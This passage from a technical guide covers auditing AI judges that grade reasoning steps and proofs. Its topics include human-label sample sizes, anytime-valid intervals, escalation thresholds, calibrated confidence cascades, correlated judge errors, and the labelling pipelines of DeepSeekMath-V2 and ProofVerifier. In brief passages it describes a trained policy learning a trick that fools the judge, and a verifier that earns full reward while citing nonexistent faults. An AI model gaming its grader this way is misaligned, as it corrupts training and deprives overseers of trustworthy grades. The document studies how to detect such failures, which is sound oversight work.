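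The paper tested this in 500 runs of a simulation with 10,000 items, three AI judges and a target of reviewing 20% of the items. One item in five was close to a coin flip for the human rater. To get an interval 10 points wide, the adaptive method needed 620 human labels on average. Four competing methods needed between 734 and 1,121, and uniform random checks with a standard correction needed 880.

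Better targeting accounts for only part of that saving. With the statistical method held fixed, the adaptive rule for choosing cases needed 10.4% fewer labels than uniform checking to reach an interval 6 points wide. Checking the cases the judges were least certain about did about as well as uniform checking, and checking the cases they disagreed on most did markedly worse. Judges can disagree about a step where people's verdict is easy to predict, or all agree on a step that people would reject. Disagreement might still be a useful reason to send a doubtful case to a person, but in this simulation it was a poor guide to which cases to check when estimating an average.

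### Looking at the results before the audit is over

Auditors like to look at the results as they come in and stop when the answer seems clear. An ordinary 95% interval doesn't allow for this, because its guarantee covers only one look at a sample whose size was fixed beforehand. If a team recalculates the interval at ten evenly spaced points during the audit, the chance that at least one interval misses the true rate is about 19%, not 5%. A team that stops as soon as the interval looks favourable is likely to stop when it misses the true rate.

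Anytime-valid inference replaces the ordinary confidence interval with one that the team can inspect after every review. With 95% probability, every interval in the series contains the true error rate, so the team can stop whenever it likes. These intervals are usually built from imaginary bets. To test whether the judge's error rate could be 1%, an imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets that each checked grade will be right, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 1%. If the rate is 1%, the gambler's chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20. If the gambler does reach £20, the team can rule out an error rate of 1%.

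A gambler who stakes everything each time multiplies the money by 1/0.99 with every correct grade and reaches £20 after 299 clean checks, which is the rule of three again, but loses everything at the first wrong grade. A gambler who stakes about half needs roughly 600 clean checks to reach £20, but loses only about half the money at a wrong grade. The method in the paper runs bets of many sizes, in both directions, against every possible rate. At any moment, the interval contains the rates against which the average winnings have stayed below £20.

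The bets are fair even if the judges are inaccurate, because the team chooses cases for human review at random, with known probabilities. Besides the shared failure described earlier, the researchers made all three simulated judges systematically too generous in one test and raised the correlation between the judges' errors from about 0.16 to 0.82 in another. The intervals kept their guarantee in both tests.

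Being able to check the interval at any time requires many more reviews, though. In the main simulation, the anytime-valid interval was 5.4 points wide after all 10,000 items, while a single interval calculated at the end with the same budget was 3.4 points wide. Since width shrinks with the square root of the number of reviews, the anytime-valid interval would need about two and a half times as many reviews to be as narrow.

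The same pattern appears in the paper's test on real data, which comes closest to auditing a judge. The test estimated how often one AI judge agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better. The judge compared whole answers rather than reasoning steps, and the true agreement rate was about 62%. The adaptive method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the strongest competitor. But a team that fixed its sample size in advance and looked at the result once would need only about 360 labels by the simple binomial formula, with no AI help. An anytime-valid method is worth the extra labels when a team will monitor the results during a training run and act on them, but a fixed sample needs fewer labels for a weekly report.

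The guarantee also assumes that the cases come from an unchanging source and that the human labels contain no errors. Training changes the policy that produces the cases, so the interval applies to only one version of the policy, and the guarantee no longer holds if a team pools reviews across many versions.

### How much help to expect from the judge

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) derives minimum sample sizes from simulations, and a software package called evalstats applies them. The package reports no corrected statistics with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each system or condition being compared. The judge must also have graded at least 50 items. The simulations concern scores for whole outputs, but the statistics would be the same for independently chosen reasoning steps.

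Thirty labels are enough for the correction to work properly, but too few to measure a low error rate. If a judge misgrades 3% of steps, there is a 40% chance that 30 random checks will include no wrong grades. When the checks find none, the error rate could still be as high as 10%, by the rule of three. Arawjo notes that if the judge and people agree on all 30 labels, the correction treats the judge as perfect. As a cautious stopgap, the paper suggests adding two invented cases to the human-labelled set, one false positive and one false negative by the judge.

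Arawjo also measured how much the judge's grades add to the human ones. With 1,000 judged items, each human label was as useful as about 1.5 labels without the judge when ρ² was 0.4, and about 2.3 when it was 0.6. At 0.2, the gain in the worst case was only 6%, so Arawjo advises against using a judge with a ρ² below 0.2. These results fit Kim's formula closely, and Arawjo's planning formula is the same equation rearranged.

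A judge that agrees well with people still needs the correction. In one simulated case, a judge of pass-or-fail outputs reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and researchers conventionally call values above 0.8 "almost perfect". Yet statistical tests on the judge's raw grades wrongly found a difference between two equally good systems about 37% of the time, when the intended rate was 5%. A team that compares two versions of a policy using only the judge's grades could make the same mistake, for example if the newer version writes in a style that the judge grades too generously.

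It is hard to cut the number of human labels by more than half when the judge is no better than the model it grades. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved this for a common kind of evaluation, in which each output is either acceptable or not, the judge's grades are also yes or no, people label a uniform random sample, and the estimate of the model's score is unbiased. The proof also assumes that the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the model's own outputs are acceptable. Under these conditions ρ² is at most 0.5, so by the formula for the floor, the team needs at least half as many human labels as it would without a judge, however many cases the judge grades.

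If the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, at least half of its rejections must be wrong. Suppose the model gets 100 of 1,000 steps wrong and the judge misgrades 100 steps. If the judge caught every faulty step, all 100 of its mistakes would be rejections of sound steps, so it would reject 200 steps, half of them correctly. If it caught only 60 faulty steps, 40 of its mistakes would be missed faults and the other 60 would be rejections of sound steps, so half of its 120 rejections would still be correct. If it made more than 100 mistakes, fewer than half of its rejections would be correct.

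For yes-or-no grades, the squared correlation ρ² is the product of two numbers. The first is the share of rejections that are right plus the share of acceptances that are right, minus 1. The second is the share of faulty steps that the judge rejects plus the share of sound steps that it accepts, minus 1. The first can't exceed 0.5 with at most half the rejections right, while the second can never exceed 1, so ρ² can't exceed 0.5.

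Within that limit, the kind of mistake makes a large difference. In the example, the judge agrees with people on 90% of steps in each of these cases:

| The judge's 100 mistakes | ρ² | Most that each human label can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| All false fails | 0.44 | 1.8 labels |
| Half false fails, half false passes | 0.20 | 1.25 labels |
| All false passes | 0 | 1 label |

In the last row, the judge passes everything, so its grades contain no information. A lenient judge therefore saves less human work than a strict one with the same accuracy. The earlier evidence suggests that judges of reasoning tend to be lenient.

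In practice, the savings were often well below a factor of two. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible savings for multiple-choice questions and for comparisons of chatbot answers, using models from 2024 and earlier. With yes-or-no grades, the savings exceeded a factor of two only when the strongest judges graded a much weaker model. With GPT-4 as the judge, they stayed below two even when it graded weaker models. Using the judge's stated probabilities instead of yes-or-no grades increased the savings slightly.

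The limit is looser when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, each human label can be worth up to four, and if it makes a tenth as many, up to 20. Spotting a faulty step may well be easier than writing a good proof, so the looser limit could apply to a judge of reasoning. But as training improves the model, it becomes harder for the judge to make fewer mistakes than the model. A judge that is right 95% of the time makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model when 80% of the model's steps are acceptable, but more mistakes than the model when 97% are.

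Dorner and colleagues were estimating the model's score, but a team estimating the judge's own error rate needs something that predicts when the judge is wrong, such as low confidence or a second judge. The same reasoning applies to these warnings, which can at best halve the number of random checks unless more than half of the flagged grades are wrong. In the earlier example of 100,000 graded steps, 30% of the escalated grades were wrong, and the escalated steps contained 1,500 of the 3,400 wrong grades, which gives a ρ² of about 0.11. If the team used those warnings only to make the estimate from a uniform random audit more precise, it would need about 11% fewer human checks, so it should plan for nearly as many as the binomial formula requires.

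## When should the judge hand a case to a person?

A team should escalate a case when leaving the judge's grade alone would cost more, on average, than having a person check it. In symbols, escalate if

(1 − c) × L > R,

where c is the probability that the judge's grade is right, L is the cost of a wrong grade and R is the cost of a review. Suppose c is 90%, a review takes 4 minutes, and a wrong grade does as much harm as losing 50 minutes of a reviewer's time. Leaving the grade alone then costs 0.1 × 50 = 5 minutes on average, so the team should escalate. The two costs are equal at a confidence of 1 − R/L, which is 92% here.

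False passes and false fails usually do different amounts of harm, so they need different thresholds. If a false pass wastes 50 minutes and a false fail only 10, the judge needs at least 92% confidence to accept a step on its own, but only 60% to reject one.

If the rule sends reviewers more cases than they can read, the team has to raise R, because each review now takes the place of another. Raising R from 4 minutes to 10 lowers the threshold for acceptances from 92% to 80%, so reviewers see only the cases where an error is most likely. The rule also assumes that reviewers always correct a wrong grade. If they did so only 70% of the time, reviewing the first example would save 3.5 minutes on average, less than the 4 it takes.

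### Where the confidence comes from

The rule needs a calibrated value of c. A judge's confidence is calibrated if 90% of the grades it gives with 90% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Suppose a judge has 95% confidence in a group of steps, but only 85% of those grades are right. The rule puts the expected loss from an error at 2.5 minutes and doesn't send the steps to a person, although the true figure is 7.5 minutes.

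A judge's confidence helps in choosing which steps to escalate only if it is higher for right grades than for wrong ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. A judge that is right on 80% of steps and reports 80% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no reason to escalate one step over another. Researchers measure how well confidence separates right grades from wrong ones with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right grade has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

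The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the judge for a number. Another is to read the token probability, the probability the model assigns to the word that gives its verdict. A team can also run the judge several times and count how often the verdicts agree. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, added a method called simulated annotators. They show the judge a few examples labelled by one human annotator and record its token probabilities for a new case. They repeat this with examples from other annotators, five in most of their tests, and average the results. If the verdict depends on whose examples the judge has seen, the average is near 50%.

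They compared these methods on pairwise preferences, where the judge picks the better of two chatbot answers or two summaries. The table gives the results for GPT-4-turbo. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Source of confidence | Calibration error (chatbot answers / summaries) | AUROC (chatbot answers / summaries) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the judge | 21.5 / 19.4 | 0.55 / 0.55 |
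| Token probability | 21.7 / 19.6 | 0.64 / 0.73 |
| Simulated annotators with random labels | 11.3 / 7.9 | 0.71 / 0.73 |
| Simulated annotators | 9.5 / 3.9 | 0.72 / 0.76 |

The third row is a control with random example labels. It achieved about 85% of the improvement in calibration on chatbot answers and about 75% on summaries, so most of the gain came from varying the prompt rather than from imitating real people. Jung and colleagues also had the judge write out its reasoning several times, a more elaborate form of repeated sampling. This took more computation and did about as well as the simpler methods.

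Stated confidence did even worse in later tests. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested four open models on three sets of pairwise preferences, and the AUROC of stated confidence was between 0.45 and 0.50 every time. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-14B's stated confidence had a smaller calibration error than the best alternative (11 points against 17) but a much lower AUROC (0.45 against 0.78). A team that looked only at calibration would have picked the measure that failed to separate right verdicts from wrong ones. All of these judges date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

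None of these tests used reasoning steps. Preferences are partly a matter of taste, so it makes sense to simulate several annotators. Informed people rarely disagree about a step in school mathematics, so on such steps the method would mostly measure how sensitive the judge is to changes in the prompt. That could still be useful, given how well the random labels did.

### Choosing a threshold that comes with a guarantee

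Even the best measure in the table was off by 4 to 10 points, so a team can't put it directly into the cost rule. Jung and colleagues use human labels to estimate how often the judge is right when its confidence is above each level. Their calibration set usually has 500 cases. The user chooses a target, such as agreement with people on at least 90% of the verdicts the judge keeps, and an acceptable chance of missing it, which Jung and colleagues set at 10%.

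The procedure starts from a very high confidence threshold. It counts the calibration cases above the threshold and the verdicts among them that differ from the human label. From these it calculates an upper limit on the true error rate that holds with 90% confidence. If the limit is below 10%, the threshold passes and the procedure tries a lower one. At the first failure it stops and keeps the last threshold that passed. With invented numbers, the end of such a run might look like this:

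| Threshold | Cases above it | Wrong verdicts | Observed error rate | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 9.1% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 200 | 13 | 6.5% | 9.3% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 300 | 25 | 8.3% | 10.8% | Stop |

The team would keep 0.90 as the threshold. The judge would then decide about 40% of cases alone, since 200 of the 500 calibration cases are above it. The observed error rate at 0.85 is also below 10%, but 300 cases are too few to rule out a true rate above 10%.

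Statisticians call this fixed-sequence testing. The team can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most 10%. If the team instead ignored the order, tried every threshold and kept the most generous one that passed, each bad threshold would have its own chance to pass by luck.

The procedure guarantees that, for at least 90% of the calibration sets a team might draw, the judge agrees with people on at least 90% of the verdicts it keeps. That agreement rate is an average over all the kept verdicts. If the judge were right on 95% of algebra steps and 60% of geometry steps, and geometry made up a tenth of the steps it kept, its overall accuracy would be 91.5%, which meets the target. A team mainly worried about false passes can run the same procedure on the judge's acceptances alone.

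Jung and colleagues then order several judges from cheapest to most expensive. Mistral-7B judges every case first, GPT-3.5-turbo judges those on which Mistral-7B isn't confident enough, and GPT-4-turbo judges what remains. Each judge has its own calibrated confidence threshold. The "escalation" in their title refers to this handover to a stronger model. If none of the three judges is confident enough, the case gets no verdict, and in a grading pipeline it would go to a person.

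They tested the cascade on 1,000 random splits of each dataset. For comparison, they used GPT-4-turbo alone and took its token probability without adjusting it, so a 90% target meant a threshold of 0.90.

| | Summaries | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| Target agreement with people | 90% | 85% |
| Cascade: coverage | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Cascade: runs that met the target | 90.8% | 91.0% |
| Cascade: share of its verdicts from GPT-4-turbo | 43.5% | 17.5% |
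| GPT-4-turbo at face value: coverage | 89.6% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo at face value: runs that met the target | 42.0% | 0.1% |

With an 80% target on chatbot answers, coverage rose to 79.1%. When GPT-4-turbo decided every chatbot case, it agreed with people on about 78% of them.

The method works as intended in these results, but it still leaves people a lot of work. At the 90% target, reviewers would have to read 44% of the cases, or 44,000 steps out of 100,000. 90% is also a low standard for steps, because if errors were independent, a judge that was right on 90% of steps would grade every step of a 30-step solution correctly only 4% of the time.

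A stricter accuracy target needs a larger calibration set. Even if the judge makes no errors on cases above the threshold, certifying 90% accuracy takes 22 such cases, and 99% takes 230. The standard worked out earlier for 30-step solutions, one wrong grade in 585 steps, would take about 1,350.

The cost rule also applies to the confidence measure. On chatbot answers, using five simulated annotators instead of one raised the cascade's coverage from 60.9% to 63.2% and made it more than four times as expensive to run. The added coverage means 23 fewer human reviews per 1,000 cases, which could easily be worth the extra computing cost if the reviewers are mathematicians.

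The cases the judges left undecided were also harder for people. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels for each chatbot case, and on average 81.5% of annotators agreed with the majority on the undecided cases, compared with 90.2% on the others. One reviewer may therefore not be enough to settle an escalated case.

### What later methods change

*SCOPE* changes both the confidence measure and the threshold test. Judges that compare two answers often favour whichever comes first, so the method has the judge compare each pair in both orders and averages the probabilities. If a judge gives answer A a 95% chance of being better when A comes first and 15% when it comes second, the average is 55%, which the method treats as low confidence. A judge grading a single step has no second answer to swap. The closest equivalent would be to change something that shouldn't affect the grade,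 such as the names of the variables.

The threshold test in *SCOPE* is more lenient. With a 10% limit on errors, a threshold passes if the number of wrong verdicts plus one is at most 10% of the verdicts kept. The last row of the worked example would pass, since 26/300 is 8.7%. But the guarantee is weaker, because the error rate stays below 10% only on average over many possible calibration sets, rather than with 90% confidence for the set the team actually has. In the tests, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%, so many of the individual runs probably went over 10%.

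Coverage fell steeply as the limit on errors tightened. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge on MT-Bench, a set of pairwise comparisons of chatbot answers, Badshah and colleagues report coverage of 79% at a 15% limit, 54% at 10% and 7% at 5%. Judges may be more accurate on reasoning steps than on chatbot preferences, but a team that needs error rates well below 5% should expect a similar drop in coverage at some limit.

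Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found cases where higher confidence didn't reliably mean fewer errors, including GPT-4 with simulated annotators. They instead train a small neural network to produce the confidence. The network takes the judge's token probabilities under many different sets of examples, and is trained to rank verdicts that people agreed with above those they didn't, by a clear margin.

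They tested the network in two cascades with a target of 85% agreement, which should have been met in at least 90% of runs.

| Runs that met the target | Simulated annotators | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| First cascade: AlpacaEval | 90.8% | 94.8% |
| First cascade: Chatbot Arena | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| First cascade: TL;DR | 73.6% | 79.2% |
| First cascade: HH-RLHF | 46.9% | 51.6% |
| Second cascade: AlpacaEval | 72.8% | 82.1% |
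| Second cascade: Chatbot Arena | 74.0% | 77.9% |
| Second cascade: TL;DR | 59.0% | 64.3% |
| Second cascade: HH-RLHF | 37.0% | 42.8% |

The network helped in every test, but it reached 90% in only two of the eight. It also needed about 3,000 extra training examples for each dataset. Jin and colleagues blame the shortfalls on confidence that doesn't rise with accuracy. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in a strict fixed-sequence test, badly ordered confidence makes the procedure stop early, which reduces coverage but leaves the guarantee intact. How the experiments applied the test or measured success probably contributed too. Either way, a team should check its own error rate on fresh human labels rather than rely on the theorem alone.

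Another approach is to give the judge more evidence before involving a person. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), judges decided whether a single answer to a factual question was right, which is closer to grading a step than choosing between two answers is. If the judge isn't confident, the system searches the web, adds the top results to the prompt and asks again. If the judge still isn't confident, the system marks the case for human review, though the experiments included no reviewers.

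With a 20% limit on errors, web search raised one judge's coverage on the Natural Questions dataset from 7% to 82%, but raised the smallest judge's only from 1% to 14%. With a 5% limit, coverage was at most 21% on any dataset. For a judge of reasoning, the equivalent of a web search might be running a calculation through a computer algebra program. People would then check only the steps that a program can't.

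These figures call for caution for two reasons. In the main tests, another language model supplied the correct labels by comparing each answer with a reference answer, so the results measure agreement with that model, not with people. The method also searches over pairs of thresholds, one for each stage, but its guarantee holds for a pair fixed in advance. A thousand calibration cases allow up to a million pairs, and some will pass by luck. The paper also reports a version that corrects for this, but with a million pairs, it needs at least 328 error-free cases to certify a 5% error rate, instead of 59.

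*AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) uses human labels to correct the judge's verdicts on cases nobody has read. It estimates the chance that people would agree with each verdict, sends some of the most uncertain cases to people, and uses their labels to update its estimates for similar cases. After repeating this process, it reverses the verdicts it estimates to be wrong.

On pairwise comparisons of coding answers, about 101 human labels raised GPT-5.4's agreement with people from 63.9% to 67.2%. Four standard classifiers trained on 590 labels each lowered agreement slightly. For a much weaker judge, Qwen2.5-7B, about 279 labels raised agreement from 53.7% to 77.7%, though results differed by almost 10 points between runs.

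Little of this gain came from choosing the right cases for people to read. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the full system raised agreement by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.8 when the cases were chosen at random. Without the step that carries labels over to similar cases, agreement fell at least 10 points below its starting level. *AURA* sets no limit on the final error rate. Carrying labels over could be risky for reasoning, because a valid cancellation and an invalid one can look almost the same.

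### New cases have to resemble the calibration set

The guarantees in *Trust or Escalate*, *SCOPE* and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* assume that the calibration cases and new cases come from the same source. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by calibrating on answers from one group of chatbots and testing on answers from another. The cascade still met its target in more than 90% of runs, with slightly lower coverage. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches after three months, more than half of the top results had changed, but error rates stayed within the limits.

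Training a policy is a harsher test, because the policy changes in whatever direction the judge rewards. Suppose 5% of the grades above a team's confidence threshold are wrong when the team calibrates it. The policy then learns a trick that makes the judge accept wrong steps with 99% confidence, and the trick spreads to a tenth of the steps the judge grades without escalating. The error rate among all the steps graded without escalation rises from 5% to 14.5%. No step containing the trick goes to a person, so the team can't detect the problem from the number of escalations.

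The team therefore has to recalibrate during training, using human labels on a random sample of the current policy's steps.

### When judges disagree

A team can also run several judges on each step and escalate when their grades differ. This works without calibrated confidence, but only if the judges make different mistakes.

Suppose three judges are each wrong on 10% of steps. All three are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of steps if their errors are independent, and on 10% if the judges are identical. Real judges fall between these extremes. The middle row of the table is for judges that all fail on the same 5% of steps and make independent errors on the rest, with each still wrong on 10% overall.

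| The judges' errors | Steps escalated | Steps where all three are wrong | Error rate when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 27% | 0.1% | 0.14% |
| Half shared | 14% | 5.0% | 5.8% |
| Identical | 0% | 10% | 10% |

When only half of each judge's errors are shared, unanimous errors are 50 times as common as with independent judges. Reviewers also get about half as many cases, which could easily look like an improvement.

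Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measured how much real judges' errors overlap. They gave 32 models three language tasks of 1,000 items each. In two, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, it had to choose the more likely of two explanations. Each item already had labels from 100 people.

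Their first measure is how strongly the models' errors correlate, counting an answer as wrong if it differs from the most common human label. Under the design effect formula, used earlier for steps in the same solution, k judges with an average correlation of r are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes. The 32 models were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes, which implies an average correlation between 0.43 and 0.49. At a correlation of 0.48, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.1 votes.

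People also disagreed about many items, so the second measure compares the share of models choosing each label with the share of people choosing it. The result is expressed as the number of randomly chosen people who would match the full 100 as closely as the models did. This number was 2.3, 3.75 and 3.4 for the three tasks. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar models raised these figures only to about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

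Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, so it works poorly when models share the same errors. If the models' errors had been uncorrelated, averaging over 32 of them would have left about 3% of the variation, but between 34% and 44% remained. In a separate test on toxic comments with a partly different panel, 57% remained, making the 32 models worth 1.7 independent votes.

Changing the prompt didn't make the judges much more independent. Li and colleagues reordered the answer options, which changed some labels, but in 86 of 91 comparisons the new labels overlapped with the other models' errors more than they would have if the changes had been independent. Asking the same judge again with a different prompt is therefore a weak substitute for asking a different judge.

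Choosing the panel carefully helped more. The five or seven most accurate models never made the best panel of that size. Replacing one or two of them raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and increased a measure of how varied its errors were by 25% to 56%. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy. The models they replaced ranked in the top six but made much the same mistakes as others on the panel.

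Checking a proof is a different task from judging whether one sentence follows from another, so judges' errors on reasoning steps could overlap more or less than they do here. A team can measure the overlap by having people grade a random sample of its own steps. If two judges are each wrong on 10% of the sample and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 1%. If both are wrong on the same 6%, they share most of their errors, and the second judge's agreement adds little.

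### Confident errors that all the judges share

Low confidence and disagreement are both signs of doubt, so neither reveals an error that every judge makes with confidence. Suppose all the judges accept the cancelled sixes in 16/64 with 99% confidence. The expected loss from an error is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 minutes, less than the 4 minutes a review takes, so the cost rule doesn't escalate the step. The judges also agree, so the disagreement trigger doesn't escalate it either. Changing the confidence threshold to catch this step would mean escalating every step with 99% confidence or less, which might be nearly all of them.

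Random audits of unescalated cases can find such errors, and the team can use the results to improve the escalation rule. Suppose reviewers audit 300 steps that every judge accepted with high confidence, and find that six should have failed. At that 2% error rate, skipping review loses an average of 1 minute per step, so reviewing every step of this kind still wouldn't be worthwhile. But suppose 15 of the 300 steps cancel something in a fraction, and all six errors are among those 15. The error rate for cancellations is then about 40%, and leaving one unchecked loses about 20 minutes on average. The team should send every cancellation to a person, however confident the judges are, until it has retrained them.

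## How have makers of proof graders reduced human checking?

To train a grader of mathematical reasoning, a developer needs example solutions labelled as right or wrong. In 2023, OpenAI had people label every step in PRM800K, which took about 800,000 labels according to *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026). Later groups used AI judges or other programs for most of the labelling and had people check some of the results. If a label is wrong, the grader may learn the mistake and repeat it on every similar proof.

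### Discarding the solutions that two methods dispute

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues combined two automatic methods of finding the first wrong step in a solution. One used an AI judge. The other, Monte Carlo estimation, picked the first step from which none of eight completions reached the right answer. The group kept a solution only if both methods picked the same step or neither found an error, which left about 40% of 860,000 solutions. A grader trained on the remaining solutions found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels.

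Zhang and colleagues also filtered 3 million examples down to 1.5 million. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) list the grader released from this work in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, with an F1 score of 73.5 on ProcessBench. The grader that Zhang and colleagues trained on human labels scored 56.5. The released grader had nearly six times as many training examples, so filtering may explain only part of the gain.

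Discarding disputed solutions removes many wrong labels, but it also changes which errors the grader learns about. Suppose 100 solutions cancel the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. Monte Carlo estimation passes all of them because the invalid step already gives the correct answer. If the judge catches the error in 70, the filter discards those as disputed. It keeps the 30 where the judge missed the error and labels them correct. Every remaining example then trains the grader to accept the trick, even though the judge usually caught it. People could counter this by labelling a random sample of the disputed solutions and adding them back to the training set.

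Xie and colleagues tried to correct doubtful labels instead of discarding them. They first compared Monte Carlo labels with the human labels in PRM800K's test set and found that only 61% to 67% matched. Some completions reached the right answer by correcting a wrong step, and others made errors after a correct step. The researchers therefore had a language model read the successful completions, and they stopped counting a completion as evidence for a step if it explicitly corrected that step. Agreement with the human labels rose to between 67% and 71%.

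They then trained a grader over several rounds, each time replacing any label that differed sharply from the grader's own score. Its F1 score on ProcessBench reached 57.4, against 30.4 for a grader trained on the raw Monte Carlo labels. The cancelled sixes would still get through, since no later step corrects them. No person checks the new labels, so a grader that is confidently wrong can also overwrite a correct label and then train on its own mistake.

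### Using one model to check another's criticisms

For DeepSeekMath-V2, in November 2025, Shao and colleagues began by collecting 17,503 competition problems and having a model write proofs. Mathematicians gave each whole proof in a random sample a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The team then trained a verifier to predict these scores, with a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's. Because the reward depends only on the scores, the verifier could correctly fail a proof, cite a nonexistent fault as its reason, and still receive the full reward.

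To prevent this, the group added meta-verification, which checks the verifier's criticism instead of the proof. Experts scored a set of the verifier's written analyses, and the group trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those scores by judging whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the verifier's grade. The group then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted proof scores as accurately as before. But the meta-verifier was used both to reward the analyses and to measure their quality, so the verifier may partly have learned to write analyses that score well without being better. Experts would need to score new analyses to establish how much the criticism had improved.

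As the policy improved, its errors became subtler and experts took longer to find them, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling of new proofs. The verifier writes n separate analyses of a proof. For each analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier makes m assessments, and a majority must confirm the fault. If at least k of the analyses that gave the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, it gets a score of 1. The team discards any other proof or sends it to an expert.

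The paper gives no values for n, m or k. The table shows how the rule would treat a faulty proof with n = 8 and k = 3, assuming that the analyses are independent, that the meta-verifier confirms only the real fault, and that every confirmed analysis gives the same score.

| Chance that one analysis finds the fault and the meta-verifier confirms it | Labelled faulty | Labelled correct | Unresolved |
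|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.9% | about 0% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 17% | 63% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 66% | 33% |

The rule handles obvious faults well. Proofs with subtle faults mostly end up unresolved or labelled correct, so if the team discards unresolved proofs, the training set loses many of the examples that would most improve the verifier. Running 64 analyses instead of 8 reduces the share of faulty proofs labelled correct in the last row from 66% to about 4%. But if the verifier never detects a fault, the proof gets full marks however many analyses are run.

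In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human annotation entirely, so the team presumably discarded any cases it left unresolved. Shao and colleagues write that quality checks showed the automatic labels "aligned well with expert judgments". They don't report how many labels the experts checked, how those labels were chosen or how often the experts agreed with them. By the rule of three, even perfect agreement on 30 labels could still leave an error rate as high as 10%. The missing figures matter most for these last rounds, because the policy was strongest then and its errors were hardest to spot.

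Experts graded the finished system's best proofs and found that it had fully solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The verifier had passed each of these 20 proofs in all 64 attempts. These results are good evidence that the training worked, but they don't measure the accuracy of the training labels. The proofs were the highest-scoring ones after up to 16 rounds of revision, and calculating a false-pass rate would require knowing how many faulty proofs also pass all 64 attempts.

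### Accepting or rejecting whole batches

*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives much more detail about its human checks. The team also labelled whole proofs. They collected five verdicts on each proof (three from DeepSeek-R1, one from GPT-5-mini and one from Gemini-2.5-Flash) and kept the proof only if all five agreed.

People then audited the labels in batches. Each batch contained proofs from one source of problems, one writing method and one model, such as proofs that DeepSeek-R1 wrote from scratch for Putnam problems. Proofs produced in the same way tend to contain similar errors, so the team accepted or rejected each batch as a whole. The team generated a small pilot for each batch, and people checked the pilot in three cumulative rounds.

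| Round | Approximate share of the batch checked so far | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 75% |
| 2 | 1% | 80% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 90% |

The rules also required people to check at least 30 proofs per batch, and a batch that failed any round was discarded in full. People checked about 860 proofs, and 18 of the 30 batches passed, with an average agreement of 94.3%. That level of agreement is harder to reach on whole proofs than on single steps, because one misgraded step can change the verdict on a whole proof.

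The audit caught many errors that unanimous judges had missed. In one batch, where DeepSeek-V3.1 filled in missing steps of existing proofs, people disagreed with half of the labels on which all five verdicts matched. Based on the published counts, people disagreed with about 14% of the unanimous verdicts across all 30 batches, so about one label in seven would have been wrong without the audit. This fits the earlier evidence that AI judges share many of their errors.

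Passing the audit is weaker evidence than the 90% pass mark suggests. Yang and colleagues calculate that a batch with the minimum score, 27 matches out of 30, has a true agreement rate above 79.1% with 90% confidence. At exactly 79.1%, a batch would have a 10% chance of scoring that well. The binomial formula gives the chance of passing a single 27-of-30 test at other rates:

| True agreement with people | Chance of passing |
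|---|---|
| 75% | 4% |
| 80% | 12% |
| 85% | 32% |
| 90% | 65% |
| 95% | 94% |

The test reliably accepts very good batches and usually rejects bad ones, but a batch at 85% passes about a third of the time. The two earlier rounds would lower the chances of passing a little. If 100 proofs were checked with the same 90% pass mark, a batch at 85% would pass only about 10% of the time, and one at 95% would almost always pass.

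The 94.3% average is probably also too high, because it comes from the same checks that decided which batches to keep. Suppose every batch had a true agreement rate of 85%. The batches that passed a 27-of-30 test would show an average of 92%, because the test selects samples that happened to have high agreement. People could remove this bias by checking a fresh sample from each batch after accepting it.

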